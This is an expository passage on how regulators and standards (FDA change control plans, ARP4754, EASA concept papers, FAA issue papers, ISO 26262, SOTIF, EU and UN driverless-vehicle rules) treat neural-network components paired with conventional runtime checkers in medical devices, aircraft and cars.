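Under procedural sign-off, reviewers can instead assess planned updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another application.

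A plan has three parts. The right-hand column shows what each might contain if a regulator accepted such a plan for the centreline network.

| Part | What it fixes | Hypothetical centreline version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it | Retrain the network on more night pictures, keeping the same camera and outputs |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install updates, and the results a new version must achieve | Test each new network on unused pictures, and release it only if its errors stay below a stated limit |
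| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Consider whether the new network might fail more often where the checker is weak |

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's (2024) summary of an FDA draft on devices in general, the protocol must make clear which of its steps apply to each change. For a plan with several changes, the FDA recommends a table that links each change to its steps. Another law firm, King & Spalding, reports that the FDA writes in the same draft that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

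King & Spalding point out that the plan doesn't alter the legal test for when a change needs a new application. A manufacturer has to apply that test to any change the plan doesn't describe. The health-technology organisation DiMe notes that changes with a significant effect on safety or effectiveness may still need a new submission. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for this decision (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain software that finds fractures in adults' X-rays, using more images from the same types of machine. It wouldn't cover using the software on children, or allow the manufacturer to release a retrained version that failed the plan's tests.

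A plan can therefore work without a checker. The theorem allows any new network, but it needs a checker with a very strong guarantee. With a plan, people have to foresee the change and choose the right test for it. If the plan for the simulated car had required only that a new network crash less often than the old one when driving without the checker, C5 would have replaced C2, and the car would have become more dangerous. A plan for a component with a checker should also set a limit for the two together.

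Repeated attempts can weaken a plan just as they weaken a checker. Suppose an unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test. If developers train ten unsafe networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The protocol should therefore either limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one. It should also use new test pictures each time and require developers to record failed versions.

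These plans also assume that the manufacturer controls the changes. That may not be true of a device built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company may own and update. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility that monitoring after release would have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance, and the FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

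## Aviation certification

Under a long-established form of certification credit in aviation, an authority may let developers build one of two separately developed parts less rigorously if both must go wrong before an accident can happen. The European regulator, EASA, has so far been reluctant to give this credit to learned components, even though a neural network with a checker beside it seems an obvious candidate. The American regulator, the FAA, prefers to settle such questions project by project.

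### How architecture can lower an assurance level

Developers of large aircraft follow two guidelines from the standards body SAE International, ARP4754 for developing aircraft systems and ARP4761 for assessing their safety. Engineers start the assessment by listing the system's functions. For each function and phase of flight, they ask what would happen if the system lost the function or performed it wrongly without anyone noticing. The severity of the worst outcome sets the function's assurance level.

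Engineers then look at the architecture to see which errors would have to occur together to cause that outcome. ARP4754 calls such a combination a functional failure set, and each function or item in it a member. The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, gives developers a choice when a set has more than one member.

| Worst effect | Single member | One member carries the full level | Two members share the burden |
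|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A for one, at least C for the others | B for two, at least C for any others |
| Hazardous | B | B for one, at least D for the others | C for two, at least D for any others |

Suppose that leaving the runway is catastrophic and happens only if the centreline network steers wrongly and the checker fails to stop the aircraft. The developers could build the checker to level A and the network to level C, or both to level B. Each component must also meet the level its own errors alone would require. If the network could injure passengers by swerving violently before the checker reacted, that failure might be hazardous, and the network would then need level B.

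If a failure would be catastrophic, a checker can lower the network from level A to level C but no further, however good the checker is. This limits the benefit, because Dmitriev and colleagues had no finished substitutes for some of the level C objectives. If the failure would only be hazardous, the network could drop to level D. ASTM's practice for runtime assurance is more permissive and allows the complex function to have no accepted aviation assurance.

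Before claiming any reduction, developers have to show that the members are independent. Assurance levels address development mistakes, which a second copy of the network would share, so adding a copy does not justify a reduction. ARP4754A covers two kinds of independence. Functions are independent if their requirements differ, so that one wrong requirement is unlikely to make both fail. Items, which are pieces of hardware or software, are independent if their designs differ enough that the same design mistake is unlikely to appear in both. The table shows how this applies to a catastrophic failure.

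| What is independent | Centreline example | Effect on the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and items | One team trains the network; another derives a satellite-navigation checker from the hazard | Both functions and items can use the reduced levels |
| Items only | Two teams build different programs from the same requirement | The programs can use the reduced levels, but work on the shared requirement needs level A |
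| Functions only | Steering and checking have different requirements but rely on the same position program | The functions can use the reduced levels, but the shared program needs level A |
| Neither | Two copies of the network | Everything needs level A |

ARP4761 includes three analyses that look for hidden dependencies. A zonal analysis covers equipment in the same part of the aircraft, such as two computers beneath one water pipe. A particular risks analysis covers events such as a fire or a burst tyre. A common mode analysis looks for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. This last analysis is the natural place to check whether the network and its checker were trained on the same mislabelled images.

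The table of levels is an agreed convention, so it doesn't estimate how much safety the system loses when the network's level drops from A to C. Regulators have a reason to hesitate because engineers have almost no experience with neural networks at those levels, compared with decades of experience with conventional software.

### What EASA lets a monitor do

EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) sets out the agency's approach to systems that assist people (AI Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (AI Level 2). These levels describe how much authority the system has and are largely separate from assurance levels, so a system that only assists a pilot can still be critical to safety.

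EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance in place of tracing requirements to code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe its main demands in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Applicants must show that their data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled for the intended operating conditions. They must also put a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new inputs, and show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse.

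EASA expects that some applicants won't be able to do all this, because they may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. It calls the remedy for the remaining risk "safety risk mitigation". Its main example is runtime assurance under another name, in which a monitor checks the learned component's output and a traditional system serves as backup.

Whether a system needs a monitor depends on how fully the applicant has met the learning assurance and explainability objectives, whether the system has any relevant service experience, how much authority it has, and how critical it is. The applicant must include the monitor in the safety assessment and may, as a result, have to make it independent of the learned component.

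EASA accepts a monitor as compensation only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics. Suppose the centreline developers have tested their network at night but can't derive a convincing bound on its errors. A satellite-navigation monitor with automatic braking could help cover that gap. If they had never assessed night operations, they would have to do so whatever monitor they had installed.

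EASA therefore gives credit for a checker, but in a different form than ARP4754 does. The checker can justify meeting some objectives only partly, but it doesn't change the level that determines which objectives apply.

EASA will initially accept applications only if the machine-learning constituent (the part of the system that contains the trained model) has no items at assurance level A or B. It also rules out any reduction in assurance level for items inside that constituent. It plans to revisit both limits as experience grows.

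The ban on reductions seems to rule out the paired sign classifiers of Dmitriev and colleagues, which use two level D networks in a level C system. EASA would apparently expect each network to meet level C.

The rule is less clear when the checker is outside the machine-learning constituent. On a narrow reading, the system's designers could still use ARP4754 to assign level C to the steering network because of a level A checker, provided they made no further reduction inside the constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule more broadly. In their view, a learned component gets no reduction for being part of a larger system, and developers must apply the full rigour of its assigned level. On that reading, a network whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe would need level A, and EASA would not yet accept it, even with an excellent checker.

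The strict position has a reasonable basis. ARP4754's reductions in assurance level depend on engineers being able to judge whether two parts are likely to share a mistake, and they can't list the mistakes a neural network has learned. But if the network needs the same assurance level with or without a checker, developers lose a major incentive to take on the extra hardware and analysis that a good checker requires. One compromise is to allow a reduction only where the checker uses different sensors and the developers can prove that it enforces the real safety limit.

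### Rules still in draft

Issue 2 is guidance and doesn't bind anyone. EASA has since moved towards formal rules, but two major documents are still proposals.

| Document | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance for AI that assists or works with people |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| *Concept Paper*, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance that adds advanced automation and more AI techniques |
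| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | To link the general specifications to the existing rules for each branch of aviation |

EASA consults on new rules by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). It wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the framework also covers safety risk mitigation, the heading under which Issue 2 places monitors. EASA told the magazine that assurance requirements would depend on the system's authority as well as its effect on safety.

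Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3, which EASA (2026) describes as advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. Monitors could matter more at Level 3, because there may be nobody aboard who can take over. Issue 2 already treats a higher AI level as a reason for more safety risk mitigation.

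Neither EASA's summary of the NPA nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 3 mentions relaxing the ban on lowering a learned component's level. The comment period on Proposed Issue 3 closed on 12 August 2026, and in a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals. Meanwhile, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA handles early applications through special conditions and certification review items, which set project-specific requirements based on the *Concept Paper*.

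Industry is also developing its own standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, through a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard is meant to fill the gap between ARP4754, which covers the whole system, and DO-178C, which covers the software. It would set out how to specify, train and verify a machine-learning constituent before programmers implement it as aircraft software.

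EASA plans to draw on standards such as ED-324 when deciding how applicants can meet its objectives, but ED-324's expected publication date has slipped repeatedly, which leaves gaps in the guidance. EASA's September 2026 paper lists its *Concept Papers*, the NPA and its research, but not ED-324. An applicant therefore can't assume that following ED-324, even once it is finished, would satisfy EASA.

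### The FAA's case-by-case approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, contrast EASA's "standards first" approach with the FAA's "applications first" approach. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to use existing certification processes and develop new methods only where those are clearly inadequate. It intends to start with less critical functions and expand as confidence grows. Drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights would provide early experience at lower risk.

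The roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI. The FAA also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and build it.

When an application raises a question that existing rules don't answer, the FAA and the applicant can settle it in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed way to comply. Collins Aerospace used one for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how the function can meet the requirements of several FAA equipment standards.

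This shows that a developer and the FAA can agree on what evidence a neural network needs, though agreeing on a method is different from approving a finished product. The case was also deliberately easy. The function is at level D, and a pilot can ignore its advice. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so developers can calculate what it should recommend, which they can't do from the pixels of a runway picture.

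Under EASA's method, every applicant knows what to expect, but there is still no accepted way to meet some of its objectives. The FAA's method can produce an agreement sooner, but the agreement covers one function and may not help the developer of a very different one. The difference could be important for a checker because the FAA starts from existing processes, so a developer could propose the usual ARP4754 split between a level A checker and a level C network. The FAA would then have to judge whether the two were independent enough in that aircraft.

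### A level A runway system on paper

The FAA also sponsors research into more critical systems. In July 2026 it published a study by Paul and colleagues at GE on how one might argue for the safety of a neural network at level A. The study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, and the team assigned it level A to test their method on a demanding case.

The system aligns an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Each of its three cameras feeds a separate perception unit, made up of an input filter and a neural network. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

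The network already existed. Its creators trained it on 179,327 simulated images, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels to make the network easier to analyse. The table shows its mean squared error on images not used in training.

| Conditions | Test pictures | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 6,561 | 2.7 |
| Morning | 6,588 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 6,595 | 3.7 |
| Night | 6,652 | 15.7 |

The error at night is about four to six times the error by day, although the network's training data included more than 45,000 night pictures. A network trained only on night pictures did even worse at night, with an error of 21.6. The error measure combines position and heading, so it can't be used to work out how many metres off the line the aircraft would be. Averaging the error over all four conditions would hide the serious weakness at night.

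#### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

Paul and colleagues build their argument on the Overarching Properties, three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. Under this approach, developers show that the finished product has all three properties instead of completing a list of activities.

Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the people who need the system want. The team's argument depends on requirements that are correct, complete and verifiable, and on training data that match the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples. The input filter helps by keeping the network within those conditions.

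Correctness means the product behaves as specified under those conditions. Developers test the network after training, then again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The team insists that the people who train the network and the people who qualify it for certification use separate data. The ordinary code that crops and shrinks each picture must also work identically during training, testing and flight, because a difference could invalidate the test results.

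Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm. In conventional software, reviewers can look for code that no requirement explains, but a network's weights allow no such search. The team therefore argues from the network's behaviour:

1. A safety assessment identifies every way the network or its filter could contribute to unacceptable harm.
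2. For each one, engineers write a requirement that prevents or limits the harm. It can apply to the perception unit or to equipment further down the chain.
3. If some part of the network could still cause unacceptable harm, the assessment would have identified the resulting behaviour and a requirement would have dealt with it.
4. Therefore no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

The conclusion follows only if the list in the first step is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for a real-world system. The requirements also have to work. One failure on their list is that the network misreads a slightly tilted or noisy picture, so they require training data with all known variations of this kind. Such training should make the failure rarer, but it can't guarantee the right answer on the next tilted picture. They leave the quality of this requirement outside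 the scope of the study.

#### The failures left to other equipment

The perception unit can't detect a wrong estimate from a picture that has passed its filter, because it has no other information to check the estimate against. Paul and colleagues regard such an error as normal behaviour for a neural network, but they count it as a failure in the safety assessment because it could lead to an accident.

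They therefore rely on the flight management system's alarm, which sounds when all three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. They can claim Innocuity for the network if suitable requirements on the other equipment exist. Other engineers then use conventional standards such as DO-178C to verify that the equipment meets those requirements. So even an argument for signing off the network depends partly on a checker outside it.

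The wording of the alarm requirement has the following consequences.

| Estimates from the three units | Alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | No | The system can follow the two that agree, if it has a rule for doing so |
| Two wrong in the same way, one right | No | Following the majority steers the aircraft wrongly |
| All different | After 10 cycles | The system has announced a failure, but something else must keep the aircraft safe |
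| All wrong in the same way | No | Comparing the estimates reveals nothing |

The case in the last row is the most serious. All three networks could agree on a wrong position if they were trained on the same wrong labels, or if the same faded markings appeared in every camera's images. Waiting longer wouldn't help, since the alarm responds only to disagreement. An independent position from satellite navigation could expose the error.

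The study does not measure how often the networks would agree on a wrong answer. Its pictures all come from a simulated camera on the right wing, although the proposed system has three cameras in different places. The night results give some reason for concern, because if darkness makes the task harder for every network, their errors will tend to coincide, as they did in Knight and Leveson's student programs. The study's requirements also don't include any differences in training data, design or developers between the three networks. Under ARP4754, three similar units could not be assigned a lower assurance level, and the team gives every system and perception failure it lists a minimum level of A.

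Paul and colleagues provide a structure for an argument. They specify what engineers would have to show but not how to show it, and they haven't assembled the evidence for this system. They also list unsolved problems, including how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data represent complex operating conditions, and how to detect a network's failures during operation. A reviewer could use the structure to find gaps in an application, but not to approve a level A network.

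### A military route for a checked network

Military aircraft follow a different set of criteria. The US Department of Defense's handbook MIL-HDBK-516C lists the criteria a safe aircraft must meet, from its structure to its software, with suggested standards and methods for showing that it meets them. Each aircraft programme selects the criteria that apply to it.

Rowanhill and colleagues took the criteria for their filtered neural controller from this handbook. The handbook suits such a controller because many of its criteria concern how the aircraft behaves. Engineers can meet those criteria by showing what the filter permits, even if they can't explain how the network chose its command. The main questions for the centreline system might look like this.

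| Area of the handbook | Question about the filtered controller | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flight technology, which includes control | Does the aircraft stay controllable whatever the network commands? | A mathematical proof about the filter; simulations with wind and wet concrete |
| System safety | Do the filter's limits cover every hazard that the network could cause? | A hazard analysis and an independent review of the limits |
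| Computer systems and software | Could a fault in the network stop or bypass the filter? | Verification of the filter's code; tests of the partitions |

This mapping replaces a vague request to trust the network with separate questions for specialists in control, safety and software. It doesn't make it easier to answer the hardest question, which is whether the filter's limits cover every hazard.

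### The first approvals

No published evidence yet shows a regulator demanding less of a learned component in a certified aircraft because of a checker. The first approvals may not test this idea. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named two likely candidates for Europe, a system that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of the runway and a system that detects nearby aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA's first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025.

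It isn't clear whether either system has received one. EASA wrote in its September 2026 paper that industry was already exploring AI to assist aircrew. The paper listed guidance, proposals and research but no certified airborne product. That list covers the agency's own work, so it may omit an individual approval.

The Swiss company Daedalean worked with EASA on a traffic detection design, which they described in a 2021 report. Broadly, a neural network detects aircraft in camera pictures, and conventional software then tracks them from one picture to the next. The tracking can discard a brief false detection, but it can't recover an aircraft that the network never detects. The main protection against such a miss is the pilot, who still has to look out of the window for other aircraft.

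The same is true of the runway warning and Collins' cruising-altitude function. All three give information to a person who can act without them, which keeps the required assurance level low. An approval for any of them would show that a regulator can accept evidence about training data and test results. A network that steers the aircraft with nobody to correct it would need a checker to do the correcting. Such networks would come later, given EASA's current limits and the FAA's preference for less critical functions.

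## Road-vehicle certification

Driverless taxis already carry passengers, while aviation regulators are still working toward that stage through less critical functions. The car industry's main standard, ISO 26262, also allows more certification credit than aviation does. Developers can build a checker to the strictest safety level and assign no safety level to the learned component beside it.

### Splitting an ASIL

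*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes how developers determine an ASIL from three scores. They score how often a driving situation arises (E0 to E4), how severe the injuries could be (S0 to S3), and how hard it would be for an ordinary driver to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). If no score is zero, they add the three. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only quality management (QM), which is ordinary good engineering practice.

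Suppose a car's automatic braking fails to respond to stopped traffic. The situation is common (E4) and a crash could kill (S3). If an attentive driver can easily brake instead (C1), the three scores total 8 and the function needs ASIL B. If nobody is driving, the controllability score rises to C3 and the function needs ASIL D. For this reason, Schildbach expects automated cars to have high ASILs in general.

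Developers can then divide the requirement between two parts of the system, a method the standard calls ASIL decomposition. The standard permits three ways to split ASIL D.

| Split | What it could mean for a learned driver and its checker |
|---|---|
| D(D) + QM(D) | The checker meets level D; the learned driver needs only quality management |
| C(D) + A(D) | The checker meets level C; the learned driver meets level A |
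| B(D) + B(D) | Both meet level B |

The letter in brackets records the original level, which still applies when engineers integrate the two parts and test them together. The split also doesn't change the limit on random hardware failures, which Schildbach gives as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D.

All three splits require that each part can satisfy the original safety requirement by itself and that the parts are sufficiently independent. Sufficient independence takes more than freedom from interference. Developers must either find no common causes of failure or control each one with measures that suit the original level.

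Engineers often call the first split in the table a doer/checker pair. The doer is the learned component that drives the vehicle, and the checker is conventional software, as in the Simplex architecture. Under aviation's ARP4754, a network whose failure could be catastrophic would need at least development assurance level C, even with the best possible checker. ISO 26262 sets no such minimum.

### Emergency braking

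The credit applies only to hazards that the checker can prevent. If a learned driving system controls a car on a motorway, and an ASIL D checker with its own radar can only apply the brakes, the credit covers only hazards that braking can prevent.

| What goes wrong | What the checker does | Does it prevent the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| The learned driver doesn't brake for a stopped car | Brakes | Yes, if the radar detects the car in time |
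| The learned driver accelerates towards it | Brakes | Yes, on the same condition |
| The learned driver brakes hard on an empty road | Nothing, because it can only add braking | No |
| The learned driver's computer crashes | Brakes to a halt | Only partly, because the car stops in its lane |

Needless hard braking is a separate hazard with its own ASIL. If a lorry is close behind, developers might score it E4, S2 and C3, which gives ASIL C. The checker can't prevent it, so the learned driver would have to meet ASIL C by itself, and the QM in the first split would be of little use.

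One remedy is to limit the doer's braking to, say, 4 metres per second squared unless the checker also detects an obstacle. This makes needless braking gentler, but it weakens the response to anything that only the network recognises. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, and at 4 it needs about 24. The limit would therefore cause the car to hit a pedestrian 18 metres ahead whom the radar missed. Uber tried to solve the same problem of needless braking with a one-second delay before hard braking.

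A crashed computer is harder to deal with. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops after 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres, in a lane where other drivers expect it to keep moving. A lorry driver travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and brakes that deliver 5 metres per second squared, needs 100 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the lorry is 80 metres away, the lorry will hit it.

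Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 is based on the mostly unstated assumption that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe. That holds for cruise control with a driver present, but an automated car must still be able to steer and sense its surroundings after its main driving system fails, so that it can reach the hard shoulder. He expected the standard's 2018 edition to address this by treating availability as a property in its own right.

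### Koopman's case for the pattern

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the best-known advocates of the doer/checker pair for cars. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), he and Michael Wagner explain that a learned driving system is difficult to test thoroughly enough for a high ASIL. They argue that the doer can have a low ASIL if a high-ASIL checker can detect every dangerous fault in it. The advantage is greatest when the checker is much simpler than the doer.

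Koopman and Wagner caution that a monitor can break without anyone noticing, because it normally has nothing to do, so the car has to test it regularly. The basic pair also shuts down when its two halves disagree, which could again leave the car stopped in a motorway lane. They propose having a second, different pair take over. It may need to drive for only the few seconds it takes to pull over, so it can be simpler than a system that must drive for hours.

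The second pair must be able to find the hard shoulder and detect whether another vehicle is already there. If this requires a neural network, the developers must assure another learned component, though for a much shorter and easier task.

The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor detects every dangerous fault, for the same reasons that perception is hard to check. Koopman also helped to organise a 2024 expert seminar that reached a similar division of labour. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that the participants thought formal models of whole neural networks were unlikely to become feasible. The participants saw more promise in formally modelling monitors and "safety wrappers" around the learned parts, and noted that formal verification had already worked for some decision-making and path-planning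 components. The report doesn't attribute views to individuals, so it doesn't show Koopman's own view on each point.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, in which something departs from its intended behaviour. A network may miss a pedestrian in low sun without malfunctioning, even though its computer works, its program runs correctly, and its weights are the ones the developers chose. Nothing had broken in the simulated car whose monitor became less effective after retraining, either.

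ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the conditions or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. When they find a hazardous scenario, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, they improve the system or stop it from operating in those conditions. They also use test drives, simulation and analysis to search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

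The standard matters just as much for the checker. If the checker's program meets ASIL D but its radar discards echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, the checker will ignore a stopped fire engine every time, even with no fault. An ASIL split then gives no protection if the learned driver also fails to recognise fire engines parked across a lane.

Participants in Troubitsyna and colleagues' study called ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing the safety of learned components. They also objected to the idea of a safety metric for a neural network, because safety is a property of the whole vehicle.

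ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives more specific guidance. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and covers largely the same topics as AMLAS, from requirements and data sets to testing, monitoring in use and the final safety argument. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, covers the whole safety argument. It requires a safety case for the autonomous vehicle and lists many topics the case must address, but it doesn't prescribe an architecture or a pass mark. Someone independent of the development team must assess the case, though that person may work for the same company. Developers must also define measurements that would show, once the vehicle is in service, if a claim in the case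 is false. For the ASIL D checker, one such measurement might be how often it brakes for something the learned driver missed.

### Who signs

None of these standards is law by itself, so who has to be convinced depends on the country.

#### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve them before sale. The agency can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and require recalls. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none includes a test of whether software can drive. A manufacturer can therefore certify a driverless car with ordinary controls without showing NHTSA a safety case, although some states, such as California, require permits.

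NHTSA is revising this framework in pieces. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) concerns a project that examined how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. In July 2026 it also began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include one on safety cases, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

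#### The European Union

In the EU, a government authority must approve the type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driverless systems, covering vehicles on predefined areas or routes and automated valet parking. The manufacturer first signs a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The authority then reviews the documents, makes spot checks, and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. It also simulates faults in individual units to see how the system reacts. A separate certificate for the manufacturer's safety management lasts up to three years. After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

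Some of the requirements are precise enough for a simple program to check. When another road user cuts in front, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the vehicle's braking, ρ the delay before it starts to brake, and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For most vehicles the regulation assumes 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 kilometres an hour, the result is about 1.64 seconds, or a gap of some 27 metres. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

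For overall risk, a footnote in the 2022 text suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. Authorities therefore have to rely mainly on the safety argument. Manufacturers must also show that, in each safety-relevant type of scenario, the risk is no higher than with a human driver, so a good record on straight roads can't make up for a bad one at crossings.

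The regulation doesn't require a separate checker. Its "possible design provisions" include redundancy with a separate system, diverse systems that perform the same function, falling back to a partial system, and limiting the automated functions. A manufacturer that chooses a backup must explain how control switches to it and what it can't do.

If a failure prevents the system from driving, the vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by stopping in the safest possible place. A vehicle with a single computer can't do this if that computer fails. The rule therefore encourages manufacturers to include a recovery function that keeps working when the main system fails, but it doesn't require that function to check for bad decisions while the main system is running.

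The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking manufacturers can have approved.

#### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes them as parallel documents with harmonised technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States,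 that belong to a separate 1998 agreement.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

The global technical regulation doesn't bind American manufacturers either. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of the regulation, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

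Both texts centre on the safety case. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, manufacturers would support their safety case with track tests, road tests and simulation. Authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or more testing if the evidence did not satisfy them.

The available accounts of the UN rules mention no requirement for a separate runtime checker. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), automated-driving researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes the approach as "technology neutral". A manufacturer could presumably use a doer/checker pair as part of its argument or satisfy the authority in some other way.

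| Rules | Who signs before sale | Status in October 2026 | Separate checker required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer | In force, with no federal test of driving software | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer, then a government authority | In force, amended in March 2026 | No, but some fallback must survive a failure |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer, then a government authority | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Apparently not |

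There is a good case for leaving the architecture open. A rule requiring a checker might lead manufacturers to install a poor one, and it could exclude a better design that nobody has invented yet. But the authority then has to judge each architecture from the manufacturer's own argument, which takes expertise that the manufacturer is more likely to have. The EU's spot checks and fault tests help because they let the authority see the fallback working.

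### Cars with a separate safety layer

Some developers have built such layers without being required to. NVIDIA, which supplies driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, said in January 2026 that the car runs two sets of software in parallel. A learned model does the main driving, and a conventional set adds redundancy and what the company calls safety guardrails. This resembles a doer/checker pair, except that a human driver must also supervise the system.

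Euro NCAP, an independent European crash-testing organisation, named the CLA the best-performing car it tested in 2025. The tests include emergency braking for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so the result is outside evidence that the car brakes well in those situations. It doesn't show which software applied the brakes, or how often the conventional software catches the learned model's mistakes.

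Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver. The company says in its safety reports that independent collision-avoidance systems scan the road immediately ahead of and behind the vehicle, and slow or stop it if the primary system doesn't detect or respond to an object. It also describes a secondary computer that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the primary one fails. The reports don't include the miss rate of either backup.

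The outside evidence again concerns the whole vehicle. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless operation. There were nine property damage claims, compared with about 78 expected from human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with about 26. This is stronger evidence than a company's own count because it uses the insurer's data, though Waymo employees co-wrote the study. A low claim rate could come from a very good primary system with a backup that rarely acts, or from a weaker one whose errors the backup often corrects.

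Some faults got past both layers and led to recalls. In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley at about 8 miles an hour, and the backup did not prevent the collision. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles to correct software that had underestimated the damage from hitting such an object.

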